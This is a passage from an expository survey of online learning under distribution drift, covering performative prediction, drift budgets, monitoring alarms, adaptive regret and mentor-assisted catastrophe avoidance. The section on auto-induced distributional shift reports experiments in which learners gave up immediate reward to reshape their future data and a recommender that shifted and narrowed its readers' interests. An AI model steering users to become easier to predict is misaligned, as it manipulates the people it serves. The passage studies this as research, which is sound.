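Lee and Zrnic also simulated credit scoring. Some applicants altered their details to improve their scores, while an outside group didn't react to the scoring. When the outside group changed at random every round, regret was lower if its share of the data shrank quickly, but when it stayed the same, regret was lower if its share remained large. These results agree with the theory, but Lee and Zrnic chose the smooth formula that determined how applicants reacted.

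The theorem also assumes that the learner sees the full data distribution in each round. When it updates after every data point instead, Lee and Zrnic's bound grows more slowly than $T$ only if the stable model's movement shrinks faster than $1/t$. They don't know whether a better analysis would remove this condition. A learner can instead collect more data before each release, but the amount must grow with the square of the number of releases to keep the extra regret to order $\log T$. The hundredth release would need 10,000 times as much data as the first.

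Low regret against stable models is a modest achievement when those models perform poorly. The music service's regret against zero promotion is about −2.1 in total, because every other promotion strength is more profitable, but its regret against full promotion approaches 0.4 per round.

For regret against the optimal models, Lee and Zrnic use an algorithm that experiments on the population by shifting the model's parameters slightly in a random direction for half the people and in the opposite direction for the other half. It then compares the two losses, which include people's reactions, and moves the parameters in the direction with the lower loss. If the model has $d$ parameters and the optimal models have path length $P_T$, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}\,(1+P_T)$.

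This bound is much weaker. With constants set to one, 17 parameters (as in the credit simulation) and 10,000 rounds, it is 0.17 per round without drift and 1.02 with a path length of 5. For the same path length, the retraining bound is about 0.001 per round when half the data come from outside and the first model is within 1 of the stable one. If the learner can deploy only one version at a time, the regret against optimal models is of order $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}(1+P_T)$, or 0.41 per round even without drift.

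These bounds also require the loss to be convex after people have reacted. With $\mu = \beta = 1$ and a sensitivity of 0.9, Lee and Zrnic can guarantee this only if at least four ninths of the data come from outside and the responses meet a further condition. The experiment could also mislead a bank if fraudsters have accounts in both halves, because they can move to whichever version is easier to beat. The bank can then no longer tell from the difference in losses how they would respond if everyone had the same version.

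### Why low regret leads to stability

Lee and Zrnic assume that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Decisions based on a threshold can violate this assumption. For example, schools in Wisconsin offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. The actual chance of graduating jumps at the threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can have a large effect on the outcome.

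*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves, without assuming anything about how people respond, that any deterministic algorithm with low static regret produces a stable mixture of models. To use the mixture, the operator picks one of the $T$ models the algorithm produced, uniformly at random. The mixture is stable in the sense that, on the data it produces, no fixed model has an expected loss lower than the mixture's by more than the regret bound divided by $T$.

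Many regret bounds hold even if an opponent chooses each loss after seeing the learner's model, and the proof relies on this. Farina and Perdomo treat the population as this opponent. In round $t$ the learner deploys $\theta_t$, and the population responds with a data point drawn from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$. The regret bound then implies that no fixed model could have done much better on the data points that actually occurred.

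The last step is to go from losses on these data points to expected losses. The learner chooses $\theta_t$ before it sees the data point of round $t$, so the gap between observed and expected loss is zero on average, whatever happened earlier. The gaps therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and their expected sum is zero. For gradient descent on convex losses with $D = G = 1$, the mixture is stable to within 0.015 after 10,000 rounds.

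Farina and Perdomo illustrate this with an example from Perdomo and colleagues. It could describe a bank that forecasts the probability of a fraud attack each day. If the forecast is above 50%, the bank brings in extra staff and the fraudsters stay away. Otherwise they attack. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

No forecast is stable. A forecast above 50% leads to a day without an attack, for which 0% would have been best, and a forecast of 50% or less leads to an attack, for which 100% would have been best. If the bank retrains only on the previous day, its forecasts alternate between 0% and 100% and are wrong every day, with a daily loss of 1. If it retrains on all past days, starting from 0%, the forecasts are 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60% and so on. They approach 50%, and the loss approaches 0.25, the lowest that any forecast can achieve here. Retraining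 on the full history has low static regret for this loss, so the theorem applies to it.

The forecasting example needs the mixture because no single model is stable. Even when people respond smoothly and a stable model exists, finding it can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game, which has no known fast algorithm.

The result extends to several learners that affect each other's data, such as banks whose filters push fraudsters from one to another. An earlier theorem required the combined strength of the responses to be small. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 for each bank, that theorem covers three banks but not four. Farina and Perdomo's result requires only that each bank's algorithm have low regret on its own data.

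Farina and Perdomo argue that their theorem helps explain why common learning methods don't cause runaway feedback loops. It does show that, in the long run, no other fixed model would have done much better on a low-regret learner's past data. But the lender with the 20% model is already stable and still loses 0.07 per loan compared with the other model. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can be the worst ones, and they leave open the question of when stable and optimal solutions coincide.

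The same weakness affects their most general theorem, which lets the data depend on every past model and on outside drift. The theorem compares the learner with the best fixed model on the data that actually occurred. The bank that started with setting A passes this test perfectly, because every setting has a loss of 1 from then on. The best fixed model may also be a poor benchmark under steady outside drift.

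Mixtures also pose a practical problem, because the theorem assumes that people respond to the version actually in use. That is plausible for students, who each receive one prediction. But if a bank picked a version at random for every payment, fraudsters could probe the filter for weeks and learn to beat the mixture as a whole, which is not the response the theorem assumes.

### Making people easier to predict

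A news site can reduce its prediction errors by learning more about its readers or by changing what they read. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its data by preventing crashes.

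Suppose each visitor to a news site is equally likely to click on politics or sport, and the site tries to predict the click. It is wrong half the time, so its dynamic regret against a benchmark that always predicts correctly is 0.5 per round. If the site promotes politics until 95% of clicks are on politics, its error rate and its dynamic regret both fall to 0.05. The benchmark's prediction also changes in only about 10% of rounds instead of 50%, which improves the regret bound. Someone who monitored only regret would conclude that the site had become better at predicting its readers.

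This change wouldn't lower the site's static regret, because the best fixed prediction benefits from it as much as the site does, but it would lower the site's policy regret. If promoting politics from the start is an available policy, a site that leaves its readers' interests alone has a policy regret of about 0.45 per round. Accounting for people's reactions helps the lender find the better model, but it gives the news site a reason to manipulate its readers, unless the loss includes a penalty for manipulation.

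Tests on current readers could also exaggerate how well the site predicts people's behavior in general. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study systems whose predictions affect both their existing users and the wider population. In the worst case, the predictions lead existing users to behave as predicted, while the wider population does the opposite. They find a trade-off between how much a system changes the world and how much it can learn from it.

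Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms would exploit such opportunities. In one test, as in the refund example, an action reduces the current reward by 0.5 and adds 1 to the reward in the next round. The learner was supposed to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should have avoided this action. Krueger and colleagues counted choosing it as a failure, because the learner would be giving up immediate reward to improve its future environment.

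A simple learning algorithm almost always passed. But learners often failed when Krueger and colleagues trained them in large populations using *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Some learners happened to choose the action that lowers immediate reward but raises later reward. They were already receiving the higher reward when the procedure compared learners, so it copied them. Q-learning, a different algorithm, failed in three of five runs even without population-based training, choosing that action 80–90% of the time.

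They also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the recommendations used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Above 60% accuracy, it caused larger shifts than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

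As a countermeasure, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. In the simple tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level seen without population-based training, except in some settings with small populations. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

These experiments are from 2020 and used tiny models, with a single parameter in the refund-like test and a one-layer network in the news simulation. The readers' tendency to change was also built into the simulation, so we can't infer from the results how often real services change their users in this way. But a company that tests several versions on users for weeks and keeps the one with the best figures is also selecting versions by their long-term effects, even if each version learns only from immediate reactions.

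Later theoretical work shows when a system can deliberately steer people. In *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024) model people's current behaviour as a state that changes in response to the system's actions. Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against the best fixed state if it knows how people respond and can always move them a small distance in any direction. If it can't keep people near a given state, regret can grow in proportion to $T$. They apply the model, for example, to a recommender whose users' preferences depend on their earlier choices. If the news site's loss is prediction error, the best state could be the one in which everybody reads politics.

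## Can anyone check that the drift is bounded?

A guarantee for next year depends on how much the world changes during that year. Besbes and colleagues compare their variation budget $V_T$ to the uncertainty sets of robust optimisation, where an engineer decides in advance what disturbances a design must withstand. The budget is therefore an assumption that someone chooses. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* calls such assumptions standard in online optimisation, but a bank that wants to rely on a bound needs to know whether its own environment satisfies them.

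### Running without a drift figure

Many algorithms run without being given $V_T$. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) uses one such method, called "bandit over bandit". An outer algorithm picks a budget from a list, and an inner algorithm runs with that budget for a while. Over time, the outer algorithm favours the budgets that produced the most reward.

The bank can then run the algorithm, but it still can't calculate the guarantee. With constants set to one, a regret bound of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ over 10,000 rounds allows an average regret of 0.046 if $V_T = 1$, 0.22 if $V_T = 100$ and 1 if $V_T = 10{,}000$. The bank runs the same algorithm in all three cases and can't tell before launch which case it is in.

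Without outside knowledge, the only limit on drift we can be sure of is the worst case. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) uses a measure of drift that can grow by at most 2 per round, so its list of candidate budgets goes up to $2T$. For losses between 0 and 1, $V_T$ can be as large as $T-1$, which makes the bound above practically vacuous.

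The bank could limit how often the comparator switches experts instead of assuming a limit on how much the world changes. With two experts and one switch, the fixed-share regret bound is the same for any 10,000 payments, whatever the fraudsters do. But the bank doesn't know how many errors the best sequence with one switch will make, so drift now makes the benchmark uncertain instead of the regret bound.

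Guessing the budget can be worse than supplying none. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) analyses a bandit method that assumes noiseless rewards and relies on a limit $B$ on their total change. The method tries every option once and permanently drops any that is more than $2B$ behind the leader. If $B$ is correct, a dropped option can never become the best, because it can gain at most $B$ while the leader loses at most $B$. With ten options, 10,000 rounds and $B = 0.1$, the bound on total regret is about 193.

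Suppose the limit is wrong, and an option that started 0.3 behind soon rises by 0.5. The algorithm has already dropped it and loses 0.2 in every later round, or nearly 2,000 in total. It doesn't detect the rise because it never tries the option again and the other rewards haven't changed. Zhang notes that without a valid limit, the deletions have "no certificate". An algorithm that has to work without $B$ must keep checking inferior options. On some of these problems, its regret exceeds that of the best algorithm with the correct $B$ by a factor of order $(T/K)^{1/4}$ for $K$ options, which is about 5.6 here before constants.

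### Measuring past drift

Suppose each round is one payment, and a filter was wrong about a random tenth of 10,000 payments. It may have had a constant 10% chance of error, so its expected loss never changed. Or fraudsters may have used an unbeatable tactic on a random tenth of the payments, so the chance of error jumped between 0% and 100%. In that case, the changes add up to about 1,800. Both explanations produce the same kind of record, so no analysis of the record can tell them apart. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, call explicit estimation of drift "often impossible". In their setting, a learner may see only one sample from each distribution.

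Daily averages help if conditions stay the same within each day, but they are noisy. Suppose the filter's true error rate is always 10% and the bank gets 1,000 labels a day. The measured daily rate then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0095$$

The difference between two days has a standard deviation of 0.0134, and its average size is about 0.8 times that, or 0.011. Over the 364 changes in a year, this adds up to 3.9, although the true variation is zero. With daily rounds and constants set to one, $V_T = 3.9$ would give a regret bound of 0.22 per round.

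More labels reduce the noise only slowly. To bring the total below 0.1, the bank would need about 1.5 million labels a day. Measuring over longer intervals works much better:

| Interval | Labels per interval | Average change due to noise | Total over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42 | 0.052 | 460 |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 0.011 | 3.9 |
| 1 week | 7,000 | 0.004 | 0.2 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

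But longer intervals also hide real changes. Suppose fraudsters alternate between two tactics, and the filter is wrong about 5% of payments one day and 15% the next. Its error rate changes by 0.1 each day, which adds up to about 36 over the year. Every 30-day average is still about 10%, so the monthly figures show almost no drift.

Subtracting the expected noise of 3.9 from the daily total doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the true error rate alternates each day between 9.95% and 10.05%. The true variation over the year is 0.36, but it raises the measured total by only about 0.01, because small real changes are as likely to cancel the noise as to add to it. That increase is too small to detect, since the measured total varies by about 0.19 from year to year by chance.

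All of this concerns a single filter, while $V_T$ takes the largest change over every model in the class. The bank's filter might keep a 10% error rate while a rival's falls from 30% to 5%, which makes the rival the new best choice. With full feedback, the bank can score the rival on stored payments, but it can't do this for infinitely many models. The largest of many noisy changes is also mostly noise. With bandit feedback, the bank doesn't see the rival's losses at all.

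Measurements can therefore refute a claimed bound on drift but not confirm it. Suppose a supplier promises that $V_T$ is at most 0.1 a year. If a filter's error rate has clearly risen from 10% to 30% within a year, the promise was false. If the filter's error rate stayed flat, the promise could still be false, because the error rate of a model that nobody scored could have changed by more than 0.1.

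### Why past drift doesn't limit future drift

Even a perfect record of past drift wouldn't establish a useful limit on future drift. Two banks could have identical payments, frauds and error rates up to tonight but very different years ahead. At the first, nothing changes. At the second, a new gang arrives tomorrow and changes tactics every day. Any method that calculates a limit on next year's drift from past data gives both banks the same figure, and a figure large enough to be correct for the second bank is too large to be useful to the first.

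A bank could assume that next year's drift comes from the same source as the drift of past years. If the order of the years doesn't matter and the bank has records for nine past years, next year has a 10% chance of having the most drift of the ten. But the test before launch relied on the same assumption about payments, and fraudsters broke it.

A limit on future drift has to come from knowledge about what causes the drift. Some possible sources are:

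- **Physical limits.** A 10-kilowatt heater can warm 1,000 litres of water by at most about 9°C an hour, which limits how fast the right forecast of the water's temperature can rise.
- **Contracts.** Suppose a router chooses among three language models, and each provider agrees to change its model at most four times a year. If the requests stay similar, the best model changes at most 12 times. For a million requests with full feedback, the fixed-share bound is then about 0.009 per request.
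- **Controlled release.** If a bank moves 1% of its customers to a new payment app each day, the move itself can change any filter's average loss by at most 0.01 a day and by at most 1 in total.

Each of these limits covers only one cause of drift. The providers' contracts don't stop users from sending harder requests, and the slow release of an app doesn't slow fraudsters. It is hard to think of any source for a useful limit on an opponent who profits from surprising the bank.

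### Choosing how far to look back

An algorithm can still respond sensibly to drift that nobody has measured. The main decision is how much past data to use. A long window averages out noise but includes outdated payments. If the distribution changes by at most $\Delta$ per payment, a window of $r$ payments leaves an error of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{r}} + r\Delta$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. For $d = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.0001$, a window of about 460 payments balances the two terms at 0.046 each.

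Mazzetto and Upfal find a nearly optimal window without knowing $\Delta$. Their algorithm starts with the latest payment and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling, it compares every model's average loss over the latest $r$ payments with its average over the latest $2r$. If the largest difference is small enough to be noise, it accepts the longer window, and otherwise it stops. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best compromise between noise and drift. This compromise depends on the unknown drift, so the bank gets a good window but can't calculate the error.

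As with MASTER's detection tests, the constants matter. The two averages can differ by at most 0.5, because the longer window contains the shorter one. If both constants in the theorem's noise assumption are 1 and the allowed probability of failure is 5%, the threshold stays above 0.5 until the window reaches 4,096 payments. So the algorithm uses at least 4,096 payments if it has enough data, even if the fraudsters changed tactics 500 payments ago.

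Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare trained models instead of average losses. Suppose the bank trains one filter on the last eight weeks of data and another on the last two, then scores both on the last two weeks. If the eight-week filter does worse by more than a threshold that allows for noise, the data have probably changed in a harmful way, and the bank rejects the longer window. The method uses the longest window that passes this test against every shorter one. Drift shortens the window only if it makes the older data misleading for training.

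They prove regret bounds of the best possible order, up to logarithmic factors, without telling the algorithm anything about the drift. So when the learner sees the full loss on each batch, not knowing the drift adds very little regret, unlike in Zhang's bandit problems. But the size of the regret still depends on the drift. The theorems also require independent batches and a bounded, convex set of parameters, and the average losses must be either strongly convex and smooth or limited in how steeply they change. Mazzetto and Upfal don't need convex losses, but they assume independent samples, a class simple enough to learn from a moderate amount of data, and a way to find the largest difference over the whole class.

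In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) use the same idea to choose a window for estimating how well a fixed model is doing now. They also compare two models by applying the method to the difference between the models' losses. This helps when drift affects both models equally. If the error rates of two filters rise from 10% and 12% to 20% and 22%, the old data understate each filter's error rate but still correctly show that the first is better by two points.

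Their algorithm also calculates a measure of drift from the data. With high probability, this measure is at most twice the true drift within the window, but it can be zero even when there is drift, because the algorithm ignores any difference small enough to be noise. No choice of window avoids this problem. If tactics changed 100 payments ago, the bank has only 100 relevant payments, which leaves an error of order 0.1, ignoring constants.

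### An alarm for rising loss

If the bank can't limit drift in advance, it can at least watch for the harm it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe an alarm for this purpose:

1. Before launch, the operator tests the model on labelled data and calculates an upper confidence limit on its normal average loss.
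2. After each new labelled case, the operator calculates a lower confidence limit on the average loss since launch.
3. The alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

As long as the true average loss since launch stays within the tolerance, the probability that the alarm ever sounds is at most $\delta$, which the operator chooses. The losses must be bounded and the cases independent, but the distribution may drift in any way, and the operator doesn't need to know $V_T$.

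The word "ever" matters because the operator keeps checking. An ordinary 95% confidence limit has a 5% chance of error at a single check, so a bank that checks every day will eventually get a false alarm. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* by treating the test as a series of bets.

Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and bets on errors. Her money is multiplied by 1.9 after each error and by 0.9 after each correct decision. At an error rate of 10%, the average factor is $0.1 \times 1.9 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1$, so she can't expect to make a profit, and the chance that she ever reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20. If the bank raises an alarm when she reaches €20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the bank checks. If the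 error rate is 20% from the start, she typically reaches €20 after about 70 payments.

This test checks whether the expected loss has exceeded the limit in any single round. Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm checks whether the average expected loss since launch has exceeded it, and for drifting data they use confidence bounds suited to a changing average.

In one of their experiments, they gave corrupted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones, and set the alarm to detect a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it was arguably the mildest of the tested corruptions to a human eye. An alarm for any change in the inputs would also react to harmless corruptions.

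The guarantee limits false alarms, but not delays in detecting a harmful shift. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, measured these delays in a setting with few labels. At each step, their monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. A second model predicted the missing labels, and the monitor used the true labels to correct for bias in those predictions, so the limit on false alarms holds even if the second model is poor.

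| Task | Average loss crosses the limit | Alarm with guessed labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model answering questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |
| Image classifier | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |

Questions the language model couldn't answer began arriving at step 200, so it handled about 4,800 cases between the change and the alarm. These delays are for a lenient setting that allows a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter alarm would take longer. A third method, which used no true labels, didn't raise an alarm during the image experiment. The alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas also needs at least some labels, according to MAPIE, an open-source software library that includes it.

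Averaging since launch causes a further delay. Suppose a filter is wrong about 10% of payments for 300 days, and the error rate then jumps to 40%. If the tolerance is 5 points, the average since launch takes 60 days to reach 15%, even if the bank measures it perfectly. After 600 days at 10%, it would take 120 days.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm becomes likely as tests accumulate. The guarantee is only that the average time until the first false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ steps. If a new test starts every day, that means at least 20 days on average for $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 days for $\delta = 0.001$. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses a related method and finds that the expected delay in detecting a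 shift is shorter when the shift increases the loss more.

### Auditing regret afterwards

With full feedback, the bank can also calculate its regret directly by storing the payments and their outcomes and running another filter on them. If the bank's learner made 1,500 errors on 10,000 payments and last year's filter would have made 1,900, the regret against that filter is −400. This is arithmetic on recorded losses, so it needs no assumption about drift, convexity or independence.

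The benchmark can also switch between filters. To find the best sequence with at most $S$ switches among $N$ stored filters, the bank goes through the $T$ payments in order and records the fewest errors possible for each current filter and number of switches so far. This takes roughly $N S T$ steps. If the best sequence with one switch makes 1,350 errors and the bank's system made 1,500, the tracking regret is 150.

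The bank should choose the comparator before it looks at the results, because a comparator chosen afterwards may only have been lucky. If 1,000 filters each have an independent 10% chance of error on every payment, the luckiest will make only about 900 errors on 10,000 payments. An equally good learner that makes 1,000 errors then has a regret of about 100. Zhang distinguishes regret in expected rewards from realised regret, which includes luck and can be negative. The audit measures realised regret.

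If the bank blocks payments, it can only estimate the regret, for example from a random sample it lets through. The audit doesn't measure policy regret either, because the fraudsters were responding to the bank's actual filter.

The audit shows the actual regret for the past, so the theorem's upper limit on it is unnecessary there. But low regret so far doesn't guarantee that regret will stay low.

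### Can an alarm replace the guarantee?

An alarm doesn't help the learner keep up with a benchmark, so a bank that only watches learns just that the filter has failed. But an alarm combined with a rule for stopping provides a separate guarantee.

Suppose the bank switches to phoning cardholders as soon as the alarm sounds. Until then, the lower confidence limit on the average loss is below the alarm threshold, so with high probability the true average is no higher than the threshold plus twice the margin of error. For example, if the upper limit on normal loss is 0.125 and the tolerance is 0.05, the threshold is 0.175. Once the margin has shrunk to 0.01, the average error rate since launch is at most 19.5%. This is an absolute limit on the loss, which regret bounds don't give, and it holds however large the drift is.

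The limit is also loose. Fraudsters who raise the error rate by 4.9 points can stay within the tolerance indefinitely, adding 49,000 errors per million payments. After 300 good days, they could keep the error rate at 40% for 50 days without pushing the average above 15%. Once the bank has switched, its losses depend on how well the phone calls work, and the bank can't learn that from the alarm or the regret bound.

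A good adaptive algorithm is still useful alongside the alarm, because a filter that keeps up with the fraudsters will set off the alarm less often, though the bank can't say in advance how often.

Late feedback also weakens the stopping rule. If disputes take 30 days and the bank screens 1,000 payments a day, about 30,000 payments are always awaiting an outcome, and the alarm can't take them into account. The bank can limit its possible losses on them by capping the number and value of unusual payments it lets through. If it allows at most 100 a day, of at most €200 each, it never has more than €600,000 at risk on unusual payments while it waits, whatever the fraudsters do.

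## Does low average regret rule out serious harm?

A regret bound limits only the total excess loss over the whole horizon, whereas a cap on unusual payments limits how much the bank can lose while it waits for disputes. Suppose the bank screens 1,000 payments a day and has a regret of 1,000 after a million payments, an average excess loss of only 0.001 per payment. All of that regret could come from the day after a change of tactics, if the filter got every payment wrong that day and the benchmark got every one right. It could also come from 2,000 payments by customers who had recently moved to the country, if the filter wrongly blocked half of those payments over nearly three years.

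### Every period and every group

Stronger guarantees exist for both cases. The one for periods bounds *strongly adaptive regret*, the largest regret against a fixed choice over any unbroken stretch of $\tau$ rounds. Ordinary adaptive regret covers all lengths at once, so its worst case is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. Here $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, as much as the bank could lose in a whole day. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, calls adaptive regret meaningless for stretches this short.

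*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) shows how to turn an ordinary learner into one with low regret on every stretch. Like AWE, the method combines copies of the learner that run on overlapping stretches. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* describes a later version whose regret on a stretch of $\tau$ rounds out of $T$ has a bound of order $\sqrt{\tau \log T}$. With constants set to one, the bound is about 118 for a day of 1,000 payments, or 0.12 per payment. For 100 payments it is 0.37 per payment, and for fewer than 14 it guarantees nothing. Some problems don't allow a guarantee for every stretch. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (2022) proves that, under its feedback model, no controller can keep regret sublinear in the length of every stretch at once.

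*Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) gives each group its own copy of every filter. The copy predicts only for members of that group and "sleeps" otherwise. If the group has $T(g)$ payments and there are $N$ experts, the regret on the group is of order $\sqrt{T(g)\log N}$. With 1,000 experts, the regret on the newcomers' 2,000 payments could be about 118 instead of 1,000, again with constants set to one. Groups may overlap, and the bank can add new ones later. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) still builds on this technique.

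It matters that the bound depends on the size of the group. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) gives a bound of $4\sqrt{T\ln(|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{G}|)}$ for $|\mathcal{A}|$ options and $|\mathcal{G}|$ groups, where $T$ is the total number of rounds rather than the number involving the group. With ten filters, 100 groups and a million rounds, the bound is about 10,500, which is vacuous for a group with 2,000 payments.

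Someone also has to think of treating newcomers as a separate group. Even then, the bank's regret on their payments can be zero if every available filter wrongly blocks them.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

None of these bounds rules out a serious mistake in a single decision. Most regret proofs assume that losses lie in a limited range, so that good rounds can make up for any mistake. If the worst possible mistake has a loss of 1, the gradient descent bound of 100 over 10,000 rounds without drift permits a hundred such mistakes, which may be acceptable for a spam filter but not for a surgical robot.

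Standard bandit algorithms also begin by trying each option at least once. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove that when losses can be arbitrarily large, an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Caution alone doesn't solve the problem, because an untried option may be the best one. The bank choosing between settings A and B faced this problem.

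*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead lets the learner ask a *mentor*, a supervisor who can say what to do in the current situation. For example, an AI system might choose between a standard and a reduced dose of a drug for each patient, with a doctor as its mentor. A *catastrophe* is any irreparable harm, such as a patient's death from a wrong dose.

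### Multiplying the chances

In each round $t$, the system observes an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor and follows the answer. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the system's:

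$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, which assigns an action to each input. The system never observes the payoffs, because in reality we can see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Average regret is of little use in this model. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the system adds the same small risk in each of 10,000 rounds:

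| Total added risk | Average per round | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (of order $\sqrt{T}$) | 0.01 | about $10^{-44}$ |
| 9.2 (of order $\log T$) | 0.0009 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 99% |

Logarithmic regret is excellent by the usual standards, but here it makes catastrophe almost certain. Even if total risk stays constant as the horizon grows, the chance of disaster never goes away. Total risk therefore has to tend to zero, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell call *subconstant* regret.

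The total can be smaller in a longer run than in a shorter one because a system that will treat more patients has to be more careful with each of them from the start. Within a single run, the total doesn't shrink as rounds are added.

### When to ask

The system is supposed to become self-sufficient, so it can't ask about every patient. Formally, the number of questions must grow more slowly than $T$. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, any algorithm that meets this condition has worst-case regret that tends to 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

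Suppose, roughly as in their construction, that patients differ in one measurement, which falls into 10,000 narrow bands, and that knowing the right dose in one band doesn't help predict the right dose in the next. Both doses are safe at the edges of a band, but in the middle the wrong one carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of death. If the system asks about 1,000 of a million patients, it has to guess in at least 9,000 bands. About 450,000 patients then get the wrong dose, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Each guess carries little risk, but there are so many that the chance that nobody dies is about 0.001%.

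The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, the doctor might reduce the dose whenever kidney function is below some threshold. Each answer then narrows down the threshold and so helps with many other patients. The algorithm does the following:

1. It keeps a weight for each policy the doctor might be following. In a small random share of rounds, it asks her and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with her answer.
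2. In the other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights, and that policy proposes a dose.
3. It looks for an earlier patient for whom the doctor recommended the same dose. If the most similar one is further away than a set distance, it asks her. Otherwise it gives the proposed dose.

Learning the policy limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. The limit on harm relies on an assumption called *local generalization*, which says that if the mentor chose an action for one input, taking it on a similar input is almost as safe as taking the action she would choose there. The added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs, for some constant $L$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with one measurement and a million patients, the method makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001, for a total of at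 most 0.01.

The guarantee weakens quickly when patients differ in more ways. With $n$ measurements, the regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share of rounds with a question is of order $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. For a million patients, again without constants and logarithms:

| Measurements | Added risk of catastrophe over the whole horizon | Share of patients the system asks about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
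| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten measurements, the added risk falls to 0.01 only after $10^{42}$ patients.

### Environments with no way back

In the dosing example, the system only has to avoid catastrophe, and its choices don't affect which patients it sees next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to systems that also have to earn rewards and whose actions can permanently change their situation. For example, a delivery robot that drives into a canal can make no more deliveries. The paper compares the system's total reward with what the mentor would have earned if she had acted from the same starting point and faced the results of her own actions. Like policy regret, this measure includes the reward a system loses because its earlier actions left it in a worse situation.

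The proof turns a guarantee against catastrophe into a bound on lost rewards. If the robot earns at most 1 per round and its mistakes put it in the canal with probability $R$, these falls reduce its expected reward by at most about $RT$. With $R = 0.1$, the loss could be a tenth of all possible deliveries, however long the robot runs. If $R$ tends to zero, the average loss per round does too. More precisely, an algorithm whose total added risk is at most $R$ in the catastrophe model has regret on rewards of at most $(T+1)R$.

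Earlier work with mentors assumed a finite number of situations, so a system could eventually ask about all of them. The new result allows infinitely many. The algorithm's regret and its number of questions are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ is how many numbers describe a situation. Ignoring those factors, the rate over a million rounds is about 0.03 per round for $n = 1$ and 0.53 for $n = 10$. Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" for large $n$ and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

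### What the mentor and the inputs have to be like

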